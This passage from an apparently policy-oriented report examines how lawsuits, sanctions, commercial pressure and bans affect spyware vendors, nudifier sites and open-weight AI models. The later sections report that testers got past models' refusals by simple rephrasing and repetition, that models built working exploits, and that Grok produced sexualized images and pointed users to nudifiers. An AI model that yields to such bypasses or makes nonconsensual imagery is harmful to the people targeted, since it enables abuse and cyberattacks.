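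Hamilton's injunction, which bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp, could hurt NSO more than the damages. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business, and it appealed. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the order. A Meta investigator said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical and behavioral signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain in detail how he found them, because it feared helping spyware companies avoid detection.

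Hamilton denied the request in October 2026. She ruled that WhatsApp had not offered "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 because continuing might have exposed security information. A company that sues a spyware vendor may therefore have to choose between winning and protecting its users from later attacks. The injunction remains in force, but NSO now knows that WhatsApp will have to reveal more to enforce it.

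People whose phones were infected have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Pegasus infected the phones of employees at El Faro, a Central American news organization, at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. Carlos Dada, its cofounder, and his colleagues sued NSO in the United States in 2022. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, reasoning that it belonged in another country's courts, but an appeals court revived it. The lower court dismissed it again on September 30, 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal.

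On February 26, 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other people linked to Intellexa of offenses including illegal access to computer systems. They face up to eight years in prison. But Koukakis had waited almost five years for the verdict, and few other European victims have seen their cases reach one. In 2023 the European Parliament called for a fund to cover victims' legal costs and for free technical help. Rijtano found that three years later nobody had put these recommendations into practice.

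### Why Sandvine changed and Intellexa did not

Citizen Lab concluded that the attack on Eltantawy used Predator spyware and that equipment from a second company, Sandvine of Canada, had redirected his phone to it. Sandvine sells systems that sort internet traffic. Phone companies use them for ordinary tasks such as managing congestion, but a government can also use them to block websites or tamper with a connection.

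The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024, citing its role in web monitoring and censorship in Egypt. The department took it off the list eight months later. By then Sandvine had left 32 countries, was leaving another 24, and had promised to give 1 percent of its profits to groups that defend internet freedom. It later changed its name to AppLogic Networks.

Intellexa has been on the Entity List since July 2023 and under financial sanctions since 2024. In December 2025, Google's security researchers reported that it was still selling spyware and acquiring new zero-days. Of the roughly 70 zero-days they had documented since 2021, they traced 15 to Intellexa. That count includes years before the sanctions, so it is evidence of the company's capability but not of whether the sanctions slowed it.

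Several differences between the companies help explain the outcome:

- Sandvine had a large lawful business that relied on American technology and customers, and the listing endangered all of it. Intellexa sold mainly spyware, so leaving its riskiest customers would have left it with little to sell.
- Sandvine could meet the government's objection by leaving certain countries. It kept its product.
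- Sandvine was a single, visible company. Intellexa is a complex web of holding companies and vendors, as Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes it, so a sanction on one company may leave others able to trade.

Like DuPont and IBM, Sandvine gave up a sideline to protect a larger business, though it gave up more than either of them by leaving 56 countries. The effect on its customers' behavior is less clear, because a government that loses one supplier of traffic equipment can look for another, and nobody has measured how much censorship ended when Sandvine left.

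### American money in the market

While Washington was restricting spyware vendors, more American investors were funding them. The Atlantic Council's first survey of the industry, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), covered 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. The update, *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), covers 561 in 46 countries and counts 31 American investors in 2024, up from 11 a year earlier. Israel had 26 and Italy 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*.

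One of the new American investors, the Florida private equity firm AE Industrial Partners, bought the Israeli vendor Paragon in late 2024. Early in 2025 another American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, but not whether they may invest in it.

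The figures have several weaknesses as a measure of the market:

- They count investors, not dollars. Twenty small stakes would raise the total more than one purchase of a whole company.
- They come from public records, press reports and leaks, and the quality of company registers varies widely. Those in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates provide little or no information.
- Some growth reflects better searching. Of the 130 names new to the update, only 43 began operating in 2024.
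- When the researchers found no sign of activity in 2024 and no record that a company had closed, they counted it as active. The data would therefore be slow to show vendors leaving the market.

These problems make the trend in the number of vendors uncertain, but Americans did buy into Paragon and Candiru, and those two deals show that American policy did not stop Americans from investing in spyware. Some investors have stayed away voluntarily. In May 2024 Paladin Capital Group, a Washington cybersecurity investor that had once backed a maker of hacking tools, organized a pledge not to invest in spyware, which eight other firms signed.

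### Resellers that hide the supplier

Vendors can also reach customers through brokers and resellers. Brokers mostly trade in single flaws or pieces of an attack, while resellers repackage a whole product and may add training and technical support. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) studied both in *Mythical Beasts*, using documents and anonymous interviews with people in the trade.

In 2017 the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a reseller, InReach, to sell its spyware outside Israel and get around the European Union's export rules. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa's reseller Passitora through a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, ten resellers handled Pegasus sales to the government under vague contracts that hid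 both the product and NSO's role.

This system is older than the sanctions, as some of the Mexican resellers had been operating since at least 2011. But it makes sanctions easier to avoid, because a government that lists one seller may not know about the others. Roberts and colleagues found that intermediaries also raise the cost of spyware, which could discourage some buyers. They think governments could use intermediaries as control points by requiring brokers and resellers to disclose more and check their customers, much as card networks can use merchants' banks.

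Interviews and leaks cannot show how common these arrangements are. The cases that became public may be the careless ones, and brokers may exaggerate their own importance. The examples do show that a license requirement in one country can fail when a company can route the sale through another.

### Does American ownership give more control?

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thinks the arrival of American investors could be good news. He argues in *Good News* (Uren, 2025) that an owner who wants American government contracts and fears American sanctions has strong reasons to prevent abuse. Washington could tell investors in advance what it regards as reckless, instead of punishing companies afterward.

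Paragon is Uren's main example. Before the company was sold, it asked for a list of allied countries where the United States would not object to it selling its spyware, Graphite. The list reportedly included about 35 countries. In early 2025 WhatsApp revealed that about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists in Italy, had been targeted with Graphite. Paragon then ended its contracts with the Italian government.

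The Italian case also shows that a vendor may know little about how customers use its software. Paragon has no technical way to detect misuse by a customer or to disable that customer, according to a *Wired* investigation that the security specialist Runa Sandvik discusses in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (2026). Sandvik adds that the company canceled its Italian contracts instead of investigating the allegations. Paragon says its system stops working within about 12 hours without essential updates, so it could cut off a customer by withholding them. But WhatsApp and Citizen Lab discovered the abuse, and an owner in Florida would have been no better able to detect it.

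American ownership may still make a company easier to observe. AE Industrial Partners merged Paragon with REDLattice, an American cyber defense firm, and the combined business plans to list its shares on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. It would then have to publish regular financial reports. Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that the combined business's revenue rose 29 percent to $267 million in the year to June 2026. That total includes REDLattice's other work, so it does not show how much Paragon earns from spyware. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that the listing would help with transparency but was not a good sign for officials trying to limit the spread of these tools.

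Uren's argument also depends on what the American government wants. He called the Trump administration's attitude to abusive spyware a wild card, and the administration's later decisions have weakened his case.

### Washington's reversals

In 2024 the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The Biden White House paused the contract to check whether it complied with the 2023 executive order. At least 36 civil society groups had expressed concern, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, and ICE closed out the contract on January 20, 2026.

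Despite the closure, ICE had not given up spyware. On April 1, 2026, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers, and that the agency was complying with the executive order. He did not name the product. ICE may have bought Paragon's tools through another contractor, or another company's tools. In July, Senator Gary Peters asked the agency to explain its purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

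In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list, less than two years after sanctioning the first of them. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of the three. The Treasury did not remove Dilian, Intellexa's founder.

American agencies were customers before Trump returned to office. The FBI tested Pegasus in late 2020 and the first half of 2021, months before the Commerce Department listed NSO. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite. NSO has made clear that it wants American business too, and it told a court that an American agency could foreseeably use Pegasus.

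In October 2026 the European Union still had no law aimed specifically at the misuse of commercial spyware. Panagiotopoulos counted at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament among the known targets.

### When the regulator is also a customer

A government that buys a product has a reason to restrict some suppliers and protect others. Executive Order 14093 openly makes this distinction by letting federal agencies use spyware that they do not consider too risky. Vendors then compete to be acceptable, as Paragon did. This may reduce abuse if the approved companies choose their customers more carefully, but it does not make spyware scarce. The restrictions can even help approved vendors by weakening their rivals.

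Whether the government is a customer also affects how long penalties on a vendor last. The president's administration can undo the Entity List restrictions, the sanctions and the executive order without a vote in Congress. If officials in that administration want the product, a vendor asking for relief has allies inside the government. This helps explain NSO's lobbying, which would make less sense if no agency wanted its product.

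Governments also control much of the evidence, since they classify their purchases and rarely admit to spying on journalists. Outsiders, particularly Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and the security teams at Apple, Google and WhatsApp, have therefore found most of the known abuses. The contempt ruling makes their findings harder to use in court. A government could help by publishing the names of its suppliers, but that would reveal something about its own methods.

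Phone makers can raise spyware vendors' costs without government permission. In September 2025 Apple introduced a protection in the iPhone 17 called Memory Integrity Enforcement, which makes it harder to exploit a common type of flaw. This raises costs for every vendor that attacks those phones, including vendors that American agencies use. Vendors can pass the expense on to their customers, so some poorer governments may no longer be able to afford an attack, but rich ones still can.

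## Tools that fake nude images: from commercial pressure to a ban

Orders from police forces and intelligence agencies have kept suppliers of face search and spyware in business. No government agency is known to buy software that turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude. Its sellers depend on consumers, whom they reach through the app stores, login buttons and payment services of much larger companies. Commercial pressure should therefore work better on them than on spyware firms. City lawyers, journalists and some technology companies began applying that pressure in 2024, but by the end of 2026 Britain, Minnesota and the European Union had passed bans on the tools.

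### How the sites earn money

On sites that journalists call nudifiers, a customer uploads a photo of a clothed person and gets back a sexualized version or, increasingly, a short explicit video. Most sell subscriptions or packs of digital coins that customers spend on images. Many also pay a commission to people who refer customers, as the spam pharmacies did. One service claims its partners have earned $2.6 million this way, but Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the research company Graphika, could not verify the figure.

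Many operators of these sites hide their names. The first sites San Francisco sued were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). Starting such a site takes little research because operators can adapt AI models that others have published.

Mantzarlis and Lakatos (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and customers could log in to 53 with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary. *Wired* reported Indicator's estimate that the sites might earn up to $36 million a year, which is rough because outsiders cannot see the sites' financial records.

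### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites, which had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

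By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California. One operator, Briver, had agreed to leave the business permanently and pay $100,000, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that internet intermediaries helped the city, but that lawyers warned such cases could lead to free speech challenges.

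Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* eighteen months after the suit began. By then the city had served eight defendants and settled with two of them. It expected to win against at least three more because they had not responded, and it was still trying to serve another. The number of closed sites had risen only from ten to eleven, and Chiu said they were closed "at least in California". An operator that blocks Californians can keep its other customers, much as Clearview kept its government customers after settling in Illinois.

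Chiu also explained that victims rarely sue because it is almost impossible to tell which site made a particular image. Liability therefore adds little to a nudifier's costs unless a public lawyer investigates the whole trade.

### Pressure from technology companies

Meta had been selling ads to companies that make nudifier apps. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind a group of apps called CrushAI, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator wrote in *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* that its reporting contributed to the decision to sue. The suit concerned Joy Timeline's use of Meta's advertising system, so the apps would have remained lawful even if Meta had won completely.

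It did not end the advertising either. Mantzarlis (2025), in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifiers on Meta's services between September 10 and early December 2025, bringing the year's total to more than 25,000. Patane found that advertisers had replaced explicit wording with hints to avoid moderators.

Removing advertisements may also hurt the largest services least. They often get customers through referrals from adult websites and have many repeat customers, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*.

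App stores acted late. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. Apple removed more than 20 of them, and Google suspended several. In October 2026 Apple banned apps that make intimate images of people without their consent in its rules, and also prohibited developers from hiding harmful features during review. The chatbot Grok, which had made such images on a large scale, remained available in Apple's store, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

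A hosting or payment company can withdraw more abruptly. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing and commissioning fake pornography, closed in May 2025 and blamed a "critical service provider" that had ended its service. It did not name the provider, and nobody has confirmed why the provider left. That year Civitai, a site where people exchange image models, also lost its card processor and turned to cryptocurrency.

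Most nudifiers kept their suppliers. Of the ten leading sites that Mantzarlis checked late in 2025, six still offered Google logins and five still used Cloudflare. Together, the ten received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, received 1.98 million, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

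San Francisco's figure for early 2024 works out at about 33 million visits a month to 16 sites. The later count is much lower, but it covers a different list of sites and leaves out apps and smaller services. The 4 percent rise is better evidence because it comes from a single list. It suggests that the pressure of 2025 closed some sites without reducing the use of the leading ones.

Pressure on intermediaries might still work despite these figures, because nobody pursued the nudifiers' logins, hosts and payment accounts as thoroughly as one software maker had pursued counterfeiters' bank accounts.

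### Grok and the regulators

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature on the social network X. Users could take a photo that someone else had posted and have Grok show the person in underwear or a bikini, or partly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

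Regulators reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation. A European Commission spokesperson called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal", according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. X restricted the feature in January and later said it had curtailed the abilities involved.

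xAI could remove one function and keep the rest of its product, as Sandvine did when it left 56 countries, whereas a nudifier that removed the function would have nothing to sell. But Grok could still help people find nudifiers. Patane found cases in early 2026 in which users asked it which app had altered a picture, and it replied with the names of services and links to them.

The scandal also changed the political argument. Until then, the typical supplier had been an anonymous website that regulators could hardly find. Now a company worth many billions of dollars had offered a similar capability to the users of a large social network.

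### What each law forbids

Lawmakers have chosen three different targets: sharing an image, making it, and supplying the tool.

| Law | What it forbids | Target | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing a real or AI-made intimate image without consent | Sharing | May 19, 2025 |
| The same act's rules for platforms | Failing to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Sharing | May 19, 2026 |
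| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one | Image | Early 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Offering a tool that makes such images with little effort | Tool | August 1, 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for the purpose | Tool | 2026 |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Supplying an AI system that makes such images, or using one to do so | Tool and image | December 2, 2026 |

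The American federal law does not forbid the tools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) announced that in May 2026 it wrote to 12 companies that offer them, objecting that they had no process for victims to request removal of images. A company that ignores the rule risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. But a nudifier could meet this duty by adding a request form and deleting images when asked, and still sell new ones.

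An Ohio man became the first person convicted under the act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing fake images he had made with AI platforms. He had installed more than 24 of these platforms on his phone, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, an article by NCOSE, a group that campaigned for the law. Federal agencies have also seized two web domains that distributed fake pornography.

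Minnesota passed the first American ban on the tools themselves. Victims can sue the provider, and penalties can reach $500,000 for each image made and each time someone opens it (Sunil, 2026, *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps*). One image opened ten times could cost a provider $5.5 million. A large American company would have to take such a penalty seriously, though an anonymous operator abroad may never pay it.

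xAI did, and asked a federal court to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that the wording was broad enough to cover satire, such as pictures of officials in bathing suits. Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency request, partly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. His refusal did not settle whether the law restricts too much speech.

Ministers explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that the British offense depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that someone made or supplied the tool to generate such images. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gave June 29 as the date the act would take effect, although parts of a British act can start later. The government published police guidance on the new offenses on October 15.

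### How the European ban treats general-purpose tools

The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban nudifiers. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but calls the ban rushed, and points out that companies may still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU.

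The law treats two kinds of supplier differently. A company may not supply a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, whatever precautions it takes elsewhere. A company whose system has other purposes breaks the law only if two conditions hold:

- the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result, without major technical changes by the user;
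- the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

The European Union lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. For a general image generator, the ban works like a compliance cost, since the company can stay on the market by paying for adequate protection, but no amount of spending would keep a nudifier on the market. The ban does not stop companies from developing the technical ability, and it does not cover cartoonish pictures or nude images of people who consented.

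Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. A nudifier with €1 million in revenue would risk at most €70,000 for a violation, which it might treat as a business expense. An order to take the service off the market would hurt it much more, but only if authorities could find the operator or persuade other companies to block the service.

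On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. It did so under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban thus relies on some of the same companies as the earlier commercial pressure did, but Apple and Google now have to answer to a regulator.

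### Why lawmakers wanted a ban

Most cost measures take effect after an image exists. A victim can sue, or ask a platform to remove the picture, but classmates or colleagues may already have copies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Chiu also said that the spread of an image can't be undone.

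The number of victims added urgency. In a survey for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had targeted them with a fake nude. In some of those countries, one child in 25 said this had happened to them.

There was also little to lose by banning the product. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organizations called for a complete ban because the function "serves no good purpose". One of them, Thorn, said it rarely asks for a ban on a technology because bans usually involve difficult trade-offs. A charge for harm would preserve worthwhile uses, but supporters of a ban see none here. The difficulty is in defining the banned product, as xAI's complaint about satire shows.

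Lawmakers had weaker grounds for thinking they had exhausted the alternatives, because large companies were still serving nudifiers when the bans were drafted. The evidence therefore covers only partial commercial pressure. A ban does give those companies a clearer reason to stop, since a bank or hosting firm that might hesitate to judge a customer's legal business can more easily refuse the customer once that business is illegal.

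### Whether the bans have reduced use

No published study appears to measure use of the tools before and after a ban on them. The best available research concerns sharing and covers an earlier period. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums between November 2024 and September 2025 to see what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later.

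For each fake-image section of a forum, the researchers forecast activity from a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the fake-image section's activity before the House vote, then compared the forecast with actual posting afterward. They also made forecasts for the other sections, where the law should have had no effect, to see how often an equally striking gap appeared.

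| Section | Average weekly difference from forecast | Size of the departure, ranked among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

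Posting rose above the forecast in most sections, and the only decline was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section and found that 86 percent asked someone to make a fake sexual image. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Some of the increase could have come from former users of MrDeepfakes, but probably not most of it. That site had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of roughly 134 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many. Growth on Site A also began in mid-March, before either event.

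Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the act's passage caused increases, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Image generators were improving throughout the period, so sections for AI fakes might have outgrown ordinary pornography without any new law, and a forecast based on ordinary pornography would miss that trend. The British regulator also began enforcing new duties on websites in March 2025, and 4chan was offline for eleven days just before the House vote. The study better supports the conclusion that the two events did not cause a large fall.

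It also provides little evidence about the act in full operation. The researchers saw no sign that the forums were removing images, but platforms had no duty to do so until May 2026. Their closest precedent is a pair of American laws from 2018 against online sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed within weeks, and advertisements on foreign sites had increased within months.

The newer bans are too recent to judge. Minnesota's has been in force for four months and the EU's for three days, and Indicator's October 2025 traffic count predates both. A later count of website visits could also mislead, because it would miss people who switch to an app or run a published model on their own computers.

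## When the capability can be copied or comes with useful ones

Cost measures work by reducing a supplier's profit, so they barely affect people who run a published image model on their own computers. These people pay no subscription and need no app store or payment network. Cost measures also work best when a supplier can give up the dangerous capability and keep the rest of its business, as DuPont and Sandvine did. Many AI systems have no seller and can't lose the dangerous capability without losing useful ones.

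### Copies that nobody sells

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Users pay for the computing, and the developer usually earns nothing from this use and does not know about it. This is an extreme form of leakage, since users become their own suppliers.

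In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the consequences of publishing a model's parameters. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the parameters. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

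The developer may still have plenty to lose. The Beijing company Moonshot sells subscriptions to its Kimi models. In July 2026 it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It still planned to publish the model's parameters that month, which would let other companies run K3 on their own machines. A government with power over such a company could make publication expensive before it happens. A fine afterward might discourage the next release, but it would not remove the copies.

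### How far open models trail closed ones

A measure that reaches only companies that keep their models private can hold back a capability only until an open-weight model catches up. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another combined index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. For hacking ability alone, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

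| Estimate | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

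In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A few months can still make a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its results did not predict when open models would match them. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

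Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that it can build a complete working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attacks. Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger of a competitor's model, but researchers at Epoch AI also found it capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes for Firefox that the browser's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

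GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview, however. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, and Mythos Preview appeared in April.

The ranking also shows the limits of what one government can do. If American rules had persuaded Amazon to keep Ergo private, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the best freely available model, since it scored 337 on Raschka's index and Ergo scored 323.

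### How quickly the price falls

AISI also compared what closed and open models cost to use, counting only hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task | Time between releases | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months | 60% |

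These are advertised prices, which include any profit the companies make, and they cover only the tasks that both models could do. There are too few of them to give a reliable yearly rate, but other evidence points the same way. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. That August, it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

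A tax would have to rise with each new model to offset this fall in price. Keeping the cheapest of these hacking tasks at $12.50 would have required adding $12.22 to the $0.28 price, a tax of more than 4,000 percent. Users with their own computers would not have paid it. A smaller tax would matter little to serious attackers. Doubling the price of computing would raise the cost of one of the Firefox attacks to $2,000, much less than a criminal group could hope to make from it.

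### What attackers were using in late 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the effect of lower costs in a post entitled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets an AI model choose and run hacking tools by itself. Its makers had intended it for companies testing their own defenses, but attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who resell access to a company's model without permission.

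The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness and thought the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper to run in large numbers. The agency did not estimate how many of the attacks used open-weight models, so its report cannot show how much of the rise would have happened without those models.

A reseller needs customers and a way to collect payment, and the company whose model it resells can close its accounts. An attacker with a downloaded model needs neither customers nor a way to collect payment. Defenders can still raise that attacker's costs, much as Apple raised spyware vendors' costs with the iPhone 17. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily.

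### What governments can still charge

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one requires a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of almost ninety top-end gaming graphics cards. Most people who want to use such a model must therefore rent it from a hosting company, which has customers, a bank account and buildings that officials can visit.

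The hardware is also concentrated. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American rules for hosts would therefore cover most of the capacity. But a general charge on computing would fall mainly on ordinary businesses, since an attacker needs so little of it. Requiring hosts to check their customers' identities and watch for attacks would target attackers more precisely, although customers could move to a host in another country.

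Hosts matter less as smaller models improve. By these estimates, downloadable models gain an ability three to seven months after it first appears in a closed model, and it may run on a home computer within about a year of that first appearance. Once people can run it at home, governments can charge only for the next advance.

The next advance needs a large training run, which few organizations can attempt because it takes many chips and a lot of money. That makes the run a practical point to charge developers, and the last one before they can publish the model. Tan's deposit and Faivre and Cen's early taxes both apply at that point. They would work only on developers within a government's reach, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

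In August 2026, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for hacking risk, but it did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Developers that could still withdraw a dangerous model therefore faced more scrutiny than those that could not.

Charging for publication would also have drawbacks. Businesses can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics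 in a week.

### One model with many uses

In a general-purpose model, a dangerous ability comes with useful ones. The same system can help discover drugs, find flaws in software, hack, and help someone make a dangerous biological compound, but liability rules often differ by industry. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, told Canadian members of Parliament in 2026 that he expected such systems to be "difficult to treat with liability in a sector-specific way", according to the record on openparliament.ca.

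He thought it made sense for developers of something so general and powerful to bear some liability for harm, though he said the subject was a little outside his expertise. His larger concern was the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he did not think liability would remove the incentives behind it. That fits Tan's model, in which rivals ignore a loss they expect to suffer no matter who wins.

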